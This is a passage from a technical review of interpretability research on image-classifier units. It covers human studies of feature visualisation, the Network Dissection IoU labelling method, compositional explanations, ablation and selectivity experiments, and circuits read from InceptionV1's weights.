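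With photographs as examples, people scored about 80% on every network. Network size and the amount of training data made no practical difference. People scored slightly lower on the newest designs, a vision transformer and the convolutional network ConvNeXt, than on InceptionV1. Photographs helped more than optimised images wherever the experiment compared the two. Because the units were chosen at random from across the layers, the results are also much stronger evidence than the 2020 experiment that predictable units are common.

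The study also bears on whether better constraints would give better optimised images, as defenders of the method could argue. Zimmermann and colleagues stopped each optimisation according to the activation it had reached, so that pictures from different networks were comparable. They also included a ResNet trained to resist adversarial examples, because gradient ascent on such a network should produce fewer noise-like patterns. Its optimised images were more helpful than those for an ordinary ResNet, but still much less helpful than photographs.

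Human experiments are slow, so researchers have begun to replace the participants with computed measures. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel proposed one in *Measuring mechanistic interpretability at scale without humans* (2024). *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) introduces others, which use a unit's example images to estimate how clear and how polysemantic the unit will look to people. Checks against human judgements supported these measures, which often did better than the participants at the same tasks. Smaller and less accurate convolutional networks tended to score lower, as did vision transformers. The nine-network experiment found no such trend with size, though the two studies did not measure the same thing. A unit can also score highly because its example images look alike, even if its ordinary responses follow no such pattern.

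*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) comes closer to testing whether people can name a feature correctly. Participants had to predict where in a new image a feature would be active and describe what the feature represents. The analysis covers 13,400 responses from 377 people. The six models ranked similarly on the two tasks, which suggests that locating a feature and describing it both depend on how clear the examples are. However, all six were vision transformers, and the features came from sparse autoencoders, additional networks that rewrite a layer's activations as combinations of a few features from a large set. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about single units in convolutional networks.

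The strongest form of the objection about viewers fails, because people can use photographs alone, without optimised images, to predict a unit's response to a new photograph well above chance. The test with covered images gives good support to the milder objection, that people understand less than the pictures lead them to believe.

### What the extremes leave out

Nearly all the successes above come from an easy version of the task. Borowski and colleagues chose the two new photographs from opposite ends of the channel's range to find the best performance people could achieve. A participant who can tell which of these photographs activates the channel more may still be unable to predict its response to the thousands in between. In the experiment with nine networks, Zimmermann and colleagues also tested people on photographs with less extreme activations, and report that their accuracy fell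 sharply.

Geirhos and colleagues give a mathematical reason to doubt these pictures. They treat a unit as a function f that takes an image x, with pixel values between 0 and 1, and returns an activation between 0 and 1. A perfect feature visualisation supplies the images that give the lowest and highest activations, along with those two activations. The viewer may use any rule to turn these into a prediction, g(x), of the unit's activation for every other image.

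One rule always works to some extent. If the viewer predicts the midpoint between the lowest and highest activations for every image, the error can never exceed half the range. The theorem says that no rule can guarantee anything better. For any rule and any unit f, there is another unit f′ with exactly the same feature visualisation for which

$$\max_x \left| f'(x) - g(x) \right| \ \ge\ \frac{f'_{\max} - f'_{\min}}{2}$$

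For example, two functions of a one-pixel image could both give 0 when the pixel is black and 1 when it is white. One rises almost to 1 as soon as the pixel is slightly brighter than black, while the other stays near 0 until the pixel is almost white. Their visualisations are identical, but for a mid-grey pixel the first gives nearly 1 and the second nearly 0. Any prediction a viewer makes for grey will therefore be wrong by almost half the range or more for at least one of the functions.

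The result holds even if the viewer knows that f comes from a neural network, that training has fitted it as well as possible to some dataset, or that it is made of flat pieces joined together, as functions built from ReLU are. A companion theorem shows that the viewer cannot even reliably tell whether an image's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum. Guarantees require much stronger assumptions, such as that f is a straight line in a single variable, which two points determine.

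This theorem concerns what can be guaranteed in the worst case. It shows that a badly misleading f′ exists, but not that gradient descent on photographs is likely to produce one. The error may also occur on an image that no camera would take. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that the likelihood of such units in practice is an open question, and they see no conflict with the human experiments, in which people's expectations happened to suit the units they were shown. Their argument also applies to a unit's top photographs, since two functions can share their highest points and differ everywhere else, so it doesn't favour either photographs or optimised images.

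They also looked for evidence of the theory in real units, reasoning that simpler functions should be easier to understand from their extremes. For 84 units of InceptionV1, they measured how sharply the direction of optimisation turned in its first steps. People tended to be better at predicting units whose direction turned less, with a rank correlation of −0.36 between turning and accuracy. Accuracy showed no relation to a second measure, how far the whole path strayed from a straight line. They describe the evidence as preliminary.

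The objection about extreme inputs therefore still holds, and it applies to photographs as well as optimised images. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that constraining the optimisation to raise the activation only to a chosen threshold might avoid their silent units, though they expect that someone could then design a network to defeat the new method. But the resulting picture would still be a single sample from the unit's range.

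The more convincing defence of feature visualisation is that its pictures supply hypotheses about units. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert never claimed that the method was sufficient by itself, and they used photographs to correct their own reading of the supposed dog-head unit. Geirhos and colleagues likewise recommend the pictures for exploring, not confirming, what a unit detects. If a picture shows a dog's head, testing the hypothesis requires many photographs with and without dogs' heads, including those that excite the unit only moderately and those that leave it at zero.

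## Measurements of units against labelled objects and parts

If pictures suggest that a unit responds to lamps, researchers can test this on photographs in which people have marked the lamps. They can measure how much of the unit's strong activity falls on lamps and how many lamps it misses. An early study relied on people to name the units, and later studies used an algorithm for most of the naming.

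### Object units in a network trained on scenes

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, trained a network with AlexNet's architecture on 2.4 million photographs from Places. The photographs were labelled only with one of 205 scene types, such as bedroom or art gallery, so any unit that detects beds or paintings must have learned to do so without labels for them. Scenes are also better than single objects for studying whether such detectors emerge, because the objects in a room largely determine what kind of room it is, whereas a dog could be recognised from many different sets of parts, including parts that have no name.

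To see which objects the network relied on, they took photographs that it classified correctly and removed labelled objects one at a time, each time choosing the one whose removal lowered the score least, until the network misclassified the photograph. The bed remained in 87% of the simplified bedroom photographs, but the walls remained in only 28%. Bookcases remained in 96% of the simplified bookshop photographs.

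They then asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to name what each unit responds to. Workers saw the 60 images that excite the unit most, each cropped to the region responsible. Zhou and colleagues had estimated the size of this region with a test like Zeiler and Fergus's, covering small squares of the image at about 5,000 positions. In the last convolutional layer, the region was about 72 pixels across, although the network's design allows 195.

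The worker described the images' common theme in free text, marked the images that did not fit, and placed the theme in one of six groups, from simple elements and colours up to objects and scenes. The share of images that fit is the unit's precision. Precision was 84% for a unit labelled "lamps" and 54% for one labelled "shrubs". About 60% of the units in each layer had a precision above 75%.

Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, later had other raters check human descriptions of the units in every convolutional layer of AlexNet trained on Places. The raters accepted these numbers:

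| Layer | Units | Accepted descriptions | Colours and textures | Objects | Objects as a share of all units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 57 | 55 | 2 | 2% |
| 2 | 256 | 126 | 98 | 22 | 9% |
| 3 | 384 | 247 | 108 | 109 | 28% |
| 4 | 384 | 258 | 91 | 127 | 33% |
| 5 | 256 | 194 | 35 | 114 | 45% |

The other accepted descriptions name materials, parts or scenes. The counts support the sequence from simple to complex features that Zeiler and Fergus described from pictures, but the change is gradual. Object units already make up over a quarter of layer 3, and some colour and texture units remain in layer 5. The raters saw only each unit's top images, so some of the 114 accepted object units may not detect their objects reliably.

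Several units can detect the same kind of object. In the 2015 network, 15 units in the last convolutional layer detected buildings, nine detected people and six detected lamps, with each of the six responding most strongly to a particular type of lamp. A network of the same design trained on ImageNet had 15 units that detected dogs. The lamp units are evidence against the claim that one unit represents "lamp", since each responds to only some lamps. They fit a weaker claim, that each unit detects a variety of lamp for which people have no separate word.

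The objects with the most units tend to be those that help identify scenes. For each object, Zhou and colleagues counted the types of scene for which it is the best clue. This count correlated with the object's number of units at 0.84, whereas how often the object appears in photographs correlated with it at 0.54. We would expect this if units form because they lower the loss, though a correlation across objects cannot establish the cause.

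### How Network Dissection labels a unit

Naming units by hand is too slow for comparing many large networks. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) automated the task with an algorithm and a collection of labelled images called Broden. Broden merges five existing datasets and covers 1,197 concepts, each of which is an object, part, scene, material, texture or colour. Most labels apply to individual pixels, but scene and texture labels apply to whole images. A pixel can have several labels, so a black pixel on a cat's leg is labelled "black", "leg" and "cat".

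The algorithm treats each unit as if its job were to mark the pixels that belong to a concept:

1. Run every Broden image through the network and record the unit's activation map.
2. Find the threshold that only 0.5% of the unit's activations exceed, counting all positions in all images.
3. Enlarge each activation map to the size of the image, filling in values between the original positions, and mark every pixel where the enlarged map reaches the threshold. The marked pixels are the unit's mask.
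4. Compare the mask with the labelled pixels of every concept, using the score below.
5. Give the unit the concept with the highest score. If the score is above 0.04, the unit counts as a detector for that concept.

The score is called intersection over union, or IoU. For a unit's masks M and a concept's labelled pixels L,

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{\sum |M \cap L|}{\sum |M \cup L|}$$

The sums run over all images that have labels of the same category as the concept. Take a tiny photograph of 4 by 4 pixels, with 1 for a marked pixel:

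```
  unit's mask       lamp labels
  0  1  1  0        0  0  1  1
  0  1  1  0        0  0  1  1
  0  0  0  0        0  0  1  1
  0  0  0  0        0  0  0  0
```

The mask covers 4 pixels and the lamp covers 6. They share 2, so together they cover 4 + 6 − 2 = 8. If a second photograph has a labelled chair but no lamp, and the mask covers 2 pixels in that photograph, the intersection stays at 2 and the union grows to 10. The IoU over both photographs is then 2/10 = 0.2. If no other concept scores higher, the unit counts as a lamp detector.

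Bau and colleagues summarise a layer by its number of unique detectors, which is the number of different concepts that at least one unit detects. Fifteen units that detect buildings therefore add only one to the total.

They also checked the labels against human judgement. Raters saw 15 images with the unit's strongest regions highlighted and decided whether a phrase described most of them. For units that people had already found interpretable, raters approved 37% of the algorithm's labels in layer 1 and 71% in layer 5, the best layer. They approved 82% and 91% of the descriptions written by people for the same layers. Some disagreements were more about the choice of description than about the images. For one unit, the algorithm chose "crosswalk" where a person had written "horizontal lines".

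### What an IoU of 0.04 means

A cut-off of 0.04 is stricter than it looks on a scale that ends at 1, because no unit could score near 1 for most concepts. Suppose that lamps cover 2% of the pixels and the unit's mask covers 0.5%. A mask that lay entirely on lamps would score only 0.5/2 = 0.25, because it is too small to cover them all. A mask placed at random would score about 0.004, a tenth of the cut-off. A mask of this size could never reach 0.04 for a concept that fills more than 12.5% of the pixels, as sky or walls might.

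The cut-off is still easy to pass. In the same example, a unit with an IoU of exactly 0.04 has about 19% of its mask on lamps, and the mask covers about 5% of the lamp pixels. Some of this mismatch is geometric. AlexNet's last convolutional layer produces 13-by-13 maps, so an enlarged mask is a smooth blob that cannot follow a lamp's outline. A unit's response may also be off-centre in its receptive field, which shifts the mask by a few pixels.

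Some units in the 2015 scene network outlined an object poorly but were still selective for it. Zhou and colleagues tested the network's units on a separate set of fully labelled photographs. For billiard tables the IoU was 0.032, below the later cut-off of 0.04, but the average precision was 42.6%. Average precision is high when a detector finds most of the true cases and ranks them above false ones. For beds the two figures were 0.246 and 81.1%. A low IoU is therefore weak evidence that a unit is unselective. Conversely, an IoU just above 0.04 does not make a unit a dependable detector, and a count of "detectors" includes both these units and much better ones, such as some units for buses and aeroplanes in ResNet and DenseNet that score above 0.25.

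Bau and colleagues report that other cut-offs change the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks they compared, so the comparisons are more trustworthy than the totals. The activation threshold affects a unit's label more. In an example from Zhou, Bau and colleagues, the top 0.5% of activations best matched paintings for one unit and horses for another. When they loosened the threshold, the best label for both units was the colour brown. "Horse" describes the second unit's strongest responses, while "brown" describes a wider part of its range. Network Dissection searches the whole dataset for these strong responses, which is clearly better than looking at nine patches, but its labels still leave out most of what the unit does.

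### Differences between architectures and training methods

The algorithm needs no extra training, so the researchers could apply it to many networks. In the last convolutional layer, ResNet had the most unique detectors, followed by DenseNet (a design with many more direct connections between layers), VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Networks trained on Places had more unique detectors than those trained on ImageNet.

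Zhou, Bau and colleagues warn that this measure may favour large networks, since a layer with more units has more chances to match something. VGG had the most detectors as a share of its units. They tested the effect of width by removing AlexNet's fully connected layers and increasing its fifth layer from 256 units to 768. The number of unique detectors rose considerably, while accuracy fell by only about half a percentage point. Widening the layer further, to 1,024 or 2,048 units, did not add a significant number of new concepts. Either the network could not separate any more concepts, or more would not have helped it to classify scenes.

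They also retrained AlexNet on Places with one change at a time:

| Training | Accuracy | Effect on detectors in layer 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Different random starting weights (three runs) | about 50.0% | similar numbers |
| No dropout | 49.2% | more for textures, fewer for objects |
| Batch normalisation added | 50.5% | far fewer |

Dropout, applied here to the fully connected layers, switches off randomly chosen units at each training step. Batch normalisation rescales each unit's values using their average and spread over the current batch of images. Batch normalisation slightly improved accuracy but greatly reduced the number of detectors, which is good evidence that a network can classify as well with fewer units that match a concept.

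It is less clear why batch normalisation has this effect. Zhou, Bau and colleagues suggest that it lets training mix the units' roles more easily, but they did not test this. Batch normalisation does not always prevent concept-like units, since ResNet and DenseNet both use it and had the highest numbers of unique detectors.

The training task also affects which detectors form. Zhou, Bau and colleagues examined 12 networks trained by self-supervision, in which the correct answers come from the data instead of human labels. The tasks included solving jigsaw puzzles, restoring colour to grey images and predicting the sound that goes with a video frame. These networks had many texture detectors but relatively few object detectors. Almost none of the units in the colour-restoring network, which takes only grey images as input, detected colours. The sound network had some units for objects, perhaps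 because people and cars make characteristic sounds. By contrast, many object detectors formed in a ResNet trained to write captions, which suggests that they can form even when the labels are not a list of classes.

### Units compared with random directions

All these counts are based on the assumption that single units are the right things to examine. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) had argued against this in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. If φ(x) is the list of a layer's activations for image x, a direction with weights v has the value ⟨φ(x), v⟩. They collected the images that gave the highest values for single units and for random directions, and found that the two sets looked equally meaningful.

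In a convolutional network trained on MNIST, the top images for one unit were digits with a diagonal straight stroke, and those for one random direction were digits with a loop at the lower left. In AlexNet, the top photographs for both units and random directions also seemed to share features. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that there is "no distinction" between high-level units and random combinations of them, and that the information belongs to the layer as a whole. They based this on short rows of top images judged by eye, and did not count how many rows looked coherent or compare any with labels.

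Bau and colleagues used Network Dissection to test whether random directions are as meaningful as units. They took the 256 units in the fifth layer of AlexNet trained on Places and applied a random rotation to their activations at each position, which made each new unit a weighted sum of all the old ones. If random directions were as meaningful as units, the new units would match about as many concepts, though different ones. Instead, the number of unique detectors fell by 80%. Smaller rotations in the same direction caused smaller losses. Zhou, Bau and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on networks trained on Places365 and on ImageNet, and the number of unique detectors dropped in both.

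The rotation loses no information, as a case with two units shows. Suppose that unit W responds only to wheels and unit D only to dogs, and rotate them as follows:

$$r_1 = 0.6\,W + 0.8\,D, \qquad r_2 = -0.8\,W + 0.6\,D$$

A wheel with W = 10 and D = 0 gives r₁ = 6 and r₂ = −8. A dog with W = 0 and D = 10 gives r₁ = 8 and r₂ = 6. The new unit r₁ responds to both, so there is no longer a wheel detector, although r₂ is still higher for dogs than for wheels. The next layer can recover W by computing 0.6r₁ − 0.8r₂, which is 3.6 + 6.4 = 10 for the wheel and 4.8 − 4.8 = 0 for the dog.

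The same is true of all 256 units. If g stands for the layers above, and Qᵀ for the reverse rotation, then

$$g\big(Q^{\top} Q\,\varphi(x)\big) = g\big(\varphi(x)\big)$$

If the upper layers first reverse the rotation, the network therefore gives exactly the same answers as before. Zhou, Bau and colleagues also checked that new layers can be trained on rotated units. They froze the convolutional layers of a network with an accuracy of 50.3% and trained new fully connected layers on top. Accuracy rose to 51.9% with the original units and 51.7% with the rotated ones.

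One of their examples suggests why Szegedy and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. For some concepts, including heads, the top patches of a rotated unit look highly consistent, but the unit's IoU over the whole dataset is lower than that of the best original unit. A random direction can therefore have consistent top images and still match the concept poorly in other images.

The rotation test is strong evidence that units in this layer match nameable concepts more often than random directions do. This is hard to explain if the concepts come only from the viewer or the label list, because the rotation didn't change the labels. However, Szegedy and colleagues were concerned mainly with a network's last feature layer, whereas Bau and colleagues rotated a convolutional layer. The test also doesn't compare units with the best direction for each concept, which Net2Vec tries to find by learning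 a combination of units.

### How many parts of objects have a detector

With Network Dissection, researchers start from a unit and look for the concept that best matches it. In *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?* (2016), Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari started from the concepts and counted how many had a good detector. They tested 105 parts of 16 kinds of object, using PASCAL-Part, a set of photographs in which people have outlined the parts of objects. Their main network was an AlexNet trained on ImageNet and then trained further to detect objects.

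They made it much easier for the units to match the parts. They examined only the area around the relevant object, in photographs that the network had seen during training. For each part and unit, they fitted a correction that moved and resized the unit's detections to match the part. They also searched for the best combination of units for each part, which in layer 5 contained about 19 units on average. But they counted a detection as correct only if its box had an IoU of at least 0.4 with the labelled box, a much stricter standard than the cut-off in Network Dissection.

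These are some of the average precisions in layer 5:

| Part | Best single unit | Best combination |
|---|---|---|
| horse's torso | 65.2% | 72.3% |
| person's head | 58.2% | 58.2% |
| cow's head | 24.6% | 41.7% |
| cat's ear | 17.5% | 20.3% |
| person's foot | 1.6% | 2.6% |
| average of all 105 parts | 19.0% | 24.2% |

One unit did as well as any combination of units for people's heads, but cows' heads required 34. This is direct evidence that different units can respond to different appearances of the same part. Without the fitted corrections, the average for the best single unit would have been only 6.1%.

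Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues counted a part as having emerged if the best combination in layer 5 had an average precision above 30%, a threshold they call generous. Only 34 of the 105 parts met it. The number rose to 71 when they ignored false alarms and required only that a combination find more than half of the part's instances. Many combinations therefore respond to a part most of the time but also to much else. Larger parts did better, with a correlation of 0.7 between a part's relative size and its average precision. Some small parts that help to identify their object, such as wheels, were exceptions.

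For detecting parts, the best combinations in layer 5 had an average precision of 23.2% in an AlexNet trained on ImageNet and 18.1% in one trained on Places. Bau and colleagues, however, had found more detectors overall, including more object detectors, in networks trained on Places. Both results make sense if a scene classifier needs to detect whole objects and an object classifier needs to detect their parts.

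#### Human judgements of the same units

PASCAL-Part does not label everything, so Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues also asked two expert annotators to judge all 256 units of layer 5. For each unit and each of the 16 kinds of object, an annotator looked at the ten images of that object that activated the unit most. If the highlighted areas covered the same thing in at least seven of the ten images, the annotator named it. The annotators agreed on the type of answer in 79% of the cases that both judged.

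On average, 7% of the units responded consistently to a part of the object, 3% to background such as grass or road, and 10% to something else, often a colour, a texture or a piece of a part. About 78% did not respond consistently to anything the annotators could identify.

Gonzalez-Garcia's annotators judged each unit separately on 16 objects, such as cars, cats and cows. A unit that responds only to dogs' snouts would fail for most of them, so the 78% is not the share of units that never match a concept. Raters of the scene network accepted descriptions for 194 of 256 units, but they judged each unit on its strongest images of any kind, so the two results do not necessarily contradict each other.

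Looking at one object at a time also revealed units that a single label would misdescribe. One unit responded to car wheels, cow legs and cat paws. It may be polysemantic, or it may respond to a shape that all three share but that has no name.

Annotators judged that 59 of the parts labelled in PASCAL-Part had a unit, compared with 34 by average precision. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues attribute the difference to the ten images, which show only a unit's strongest responses. They suggest this is also why earlier work based on a few images gave too favourable an impression. The annotators also named 29 parts that the dataset does not label, such as bicycle spokes and bottle necks, so their larger total was not only due to leniency.

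### Descriptions that combine several concepts

A unit can respond to something specific and still score badly because the label list has no word for it. Zhou, Bau and colleagues give the corner of a room as an example of a concept missing from Broden. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) reduced this problem by joining labels with AND, OR and NOT. They examined the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of an 18-layer ResNet trained on Places365.

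Their method makes masks in the same way as Network Dissection and scores single concepts first. It then keeps the ten best descriptions, adds another concept to each, scores the results and repeats. Network Dissection labels unit 106 "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A description of three concepts raises this to 0.12, and one of ten raises it to 0.17. The longest description includes volleyball courts, baseball fields and tennis courts but excludes football fields, so the unit seems to detect many kinds of sports grounds.

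The average IoU rose from 0.059 for single-concept descriptions to 0.099 for descriptions of up to ten concepts. Some of this increase is automatic, because the longer descriptions include the shorter ones and the search picks whichever scores best. A higher score also does not show that a description is about one thing, because OR can join unrelated concepts as easily as related ones, so polysemantic units score higher too.

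To separate these cases, Mu and Andreas read the descriptions of 128 randomly chosen units. They judged 88 of them, or 69%, to be meaningful combinations:

- In 50, the concepts have related names, as in "skyscraper OR lighthouse OR water tower".
- In 28, the names are unrelated but the things look alike. "Cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" describes a unit that detects vertical rails, for which the dataset has no label.
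- In 10, the description narrows a concept, as in "(water OR river) AND NOT blue".

The other 31% responded to at least some unrelated things, such as operating rooms, castles and bathrooms. The division depends on the readers' judgement, and people might find a theme in almost any list. Even so, it shows that a single label can hide either a broader concept or a mixture, and that either may cause a low IoU for the best single label.

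Another way to avoid a fixed list is to have a second model describe units in ordinary language. Mu and Andreas point out that this second model may itself be hard to interpret, and that model-generated explanations of decisions often refer to evidence that is not in the image. Anyone can recompute the score of a logical description from the labelled images. The more recent clarity measures in SemanticLens do not test whether a particular label is correct.

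Mu and Andreas tested some of their labels by using them to predict mistakes. The unit for water that is not blue contributes strongly to the class "swimming hole", so they coloured the water blue in a photograph of a swimming hole, and the network's answer changed to "grotto". Several other networks made the same mistake, so the cue probably comes from the training photographs. A unit that contributes to "clean room" also responds to ice and igloos. Pasting an igloo into a photograph of a corridor changed the network's answer to "clean room", but other networks did not make this mistake.

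These tests are more demanding than asking raters whether a phrase suits a unit's top images, because a wrong label should usually lead to a wrong prediction. But Mu and Andreas chose the examples and did not report how often such predictions fail across all units. Changing the photograph also affects many units at once, so it cannot prove that the labelled unit caused the mistake. To test that, researchers switch off the unit itself, as in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) and *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020).

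## Experiments that remove, edit or rebuild units

A unit may respond strongly to beds and still have no effect on whether the network recognises bedrooms, because later layers may not use its output or other units may supply the same information. Researchers usually test this by ablation, which means setting the unit's output to zero for every image and, without retraining the network, measuring the network's accuracy again on new photographs.

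The change in accuracy after removing a unit can understate how much the unit contributes. Suppose the score for "bedroom" is twice the bed unit's activation plus the curtain unit's activation. A photograph with a bed activation of 5 and a curtain activation of 4 scores 14 for "bedroom". If it scores 9 for "living room", the network classifies it as a bedroom. Removing the bed unit lowers the bedroom score to 4 and changes the classification to "living room". But if the photograph scored only 3 for "living room", removing the bed unit would not change the classification, even though the unit supplied 10 of the 14 points.

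### Selective units and average performance

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, tested whether units that respond mainly to one class matter more than other units. They measured each unit's class selectivity with an index borrowed from neuroscience:

$$S = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

Here μ(max) is the unit's average activation for the class that excites it most, and μ(rest) is its average for all other classes. A unit that responds equally to every class scores 0, and one that responds to only one class scores 1.

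Morcos and colleagues ablated units in three networks: a fully connected one that classified MNIST digits, a convolutional one with 11 layers for CIFAR-10, and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet. If selective units were more important, removing them should have raised the test loss more than removing other units. On MNIST, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the rise in loss was only 0.095. On CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to raise the loss less. Most of this negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. In the ResNet, too, removing selective units did no more damage than removing others.

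Morcos and colleagues also removed units cumulatively. Among 200 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with the same design, the five that generalised best withstood these removals better than the five that generalised worst. Batch normalisation made networks more robust to the removals and made their units less class-selective. They concluded that highly selective units might even harm performance, and that explaining a network through such units could be misleading.

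However, class selectivity is different from responding to a concept. A unit that outputs 10 for the cats, dogs, deer and horses of CIFAR-10 and 0 for the other six classes would be a perfect fur detector, but its selectivity would be only 0.5, because μ(rest) is 30/9 ≈ 3.3. Morcos and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure selectivity for features. They also averaged the damage over all classes, which can hide a large effect on a few.

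### Damage to particular classes

In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues measured how removing a unit changed accuracy on each class. In one network, an AlexNet trained on the 365 scene types of Places, removing a layer 5 unit that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered accuracy by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. Removing a unit that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points.

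The average loss is small because it is taken over 365 classes. If one class loses 50 points and the others stay the same, overall accuracy falls by 50/365, or about 0.14 points. Some classes also improve slightly when a unit is removed, which reduces the average loss further.

For more than half of the units in layer 5, removing the unit lowered accuracy by over 10 points in at least one class. But the largest of 365 changes in class accuracy would usually be a loss even if the unit served no class in particular. As a control, Zhou, Sun and colleagues removed random directions from the layer instead of units. The worst-affected class then lost less accuracy, both in AlexNet and in an 18-layer ResNet. This is good evidence that the information needed for particular classes is concentrated in units more than in arbitrary combinations of them.

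They also reproduced the finding of Morcos and colleagues. Removing the more class-selective units of AlexNet tended to lower overall accuracy less, but it lowered accuracy more on the worst-affected class. The two papers therefore agree on the measurements. Removing a selective unit greatly reduces accuracy on a few classes and has very little effect on the rest.

Recognition of a class depends on several units. When Zhou, Sun and colleagues removed the five units that mattered most to a class, its accuracy fell by about 28 percentage points on average. Removing the top ten lowered it by more than 40 points, while removing random sets of units made almost no difference.

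Training can make single units less important. One version of the network was trained with a random half of layer 5's channels switched off at each step. Removing any one of these channels after training reduced accuracy on any class much less, and far fewer of the channels matched a labelled concept. This version was about two percentage points less accurate overall. Batch normalisation also reduced the damage to single classes, with little change in overall accuracy.

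### Removing the units a scene depends on

In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues tested how few units a network relies on to recognize one type of scene. They used a VGG network trained on Places365, with 512 units in its last convolutional layer. For each type of scene, they ranked these units by how much removing each one hurt recognition of that scene in the training images. They then removed the top-ranked units together and tested the network on other photographs.

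The four most important units for ski resorts respond to snow, mountains, houses and trees. The table gives the network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes, for which guessing would score 50%:

| Units removed | Accuracy on ski resorts | Accuracy on all 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| none | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| the 4 most important | 64.0% | not reported |
| the 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
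| all except the 20 most important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The last two rows show that, within this layer, the 20 units are together almost necessary and almost sufficient for this class. Other scenes gave similar results. Removing the 20 most important units for each class lowered accuracy on that class to 53.0% on average, whereas removing the other 492 instead lowered it by only 3.6 points.

Bau, Zhu and colleagues selected the units by how much damage removing them causes, so the damage itself is expected. The informative results are that removing so few units is enough to cause it, and that the top four units for ski resorts respond to things found at ski resorts.

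The same units also help explain how adversarial examples work. When Bau, Zhu and colleagues slightly altered a photograph of a ski resort so that the network classified it as a bedroom, units for snow, mountains, houses and trees became less active. Units for beds, heads and sofas became more active where the photograph contained none of these. In over 1,000 altered images, the units that changed most were those most important to the original class or the false one.

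#### Trees and doors in an image generator

Selecting units by their labels is a more direct test of whether the labels describe what the units do. Bau, Zhu and colleagues did this in a generative adversarial network, whose generator turns a list of random numbers into a realistic image. The generator learned to imitate photographs of church exteriors, which required no class labels. Its units help produce an image rather than detect things in an existing one.

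In one layer of an image generator, researchers switched off the 20 units whose activity best matched the trees in the generated images. Across 10,000 images, the area covered by trees fell by 53.3%. Buildings stayed the same, and the generator filled in plausible walls and windows where trees had disappeared.

They also forced 20 door units to a high activation at chosen positions. On buildings, this usually produced a door whose size and style suited the surroundings, and it worked especially well where there was already a window. It almost never produced a door in the sky or on a tree. The door units therefore help cause doors, but whether one appears also depends on the rest of the network.

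These results are strong evidence that the labels "tree" and "door" describe what the groups of units do. They are weaker evidence about single units, because each intervention changed 20 units at once. Nearly half of the tree area remained, so other units must contribute to trees. An image generator also has a different task from a classifier, so the experiment cannot show that a classifier's tree units work the same way.

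### Training networks to have less selective units

Ablation shows what a trained network relies on, but not whether it had to develop that way. Removing units one at a time can also miss a feature that several units share. Suppose two wheel units each add 8 points to the score for "car", and the next-highest class scores 5. Removing either unit leaves "car" ahead, 8 to 5, so neither seems important, but removing both changes the answer.

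Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, avoided these problems by changing the training. They added a term for class selectivity to the loss:

$$L = L_{\text{classification}} - \alpha\,\bar{S}$$

Here S̄ is the average selectivity of the units, measured with the same index as before. When α is negative, selectivity adds to the loss, so gradient descent reduces it. A positive α has the opposite effect. The average excludes the output layer, whose units have to be selective because each one stands for a class.

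Reducing selectivity did little harm and sometimes helped:

| Network and images | Change in average selectivity | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | from 0.35 to 0.22 | from 51.6% to 53.6% |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | from 0.35 to 0.12 | no significant change |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 2.5 times lower | none |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | about 20 times lower | about 2 points lower |
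| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 5 times lower | 0.5 points lower |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 10 times lower | about 1 point lower |

Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy. In ResNet-18, even the weakest reward tested caused a measurable drop, and a strong one reduced accuracy to about 25%.

The penalty might only move selectivity from single units to directions, which are weighted combinations of units. Leavitt and Morcos checked this by searching for the combinations with the highest selectivity. In all but the last two convolutional layers, the selectivity of these combinations also fell as the penalty grew, so it had not simply moved from units to directions. In the last two layers it hardly changed, so class-selective directions probably survive there even when single units are no longer selective.

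This is strong evidence that image classifiers don't need class-selective units to perform well. It is compatible with the ablation results, because a network that has developed a bed unit relies on it to recognise bedrooms, even though a network trained under the penalty can recognise them in some other way.

The experiment is less informative about concepts, because the penalty applies only to differences between a unit's average responses to the classes. A unit could respond to vertical edges, or to anything else equally common in every class, without being penalized. Leavitt and Morcos distinguish class selectivity from selectivity for simple features such as edge orientation, which an earlier study by Ukita found beneficial.

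### Reading circuits from the weights

Switching off a unit shows that the unit matters, but not how the network computes its response. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied this through the weights between units in InceptionV1. They use the term "circuit" for a set of features and the weights that connect them.

A grid of weights connects a lower unit to an upper one, with one weight for each relative position. The lower unit excites the upper one at positions where the weight is positive and inhibits it where the weight is negative.

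One unit in mixed4c, a layer in the second half of the network, detects cars. Its weights show that it responds when units in the previous layers detect windows at the top of its receptive field and wheels at the bottom. *Zoom In An Introduction to Circuits*, a reader's summary of the essay, also lists a detector for car bodies.

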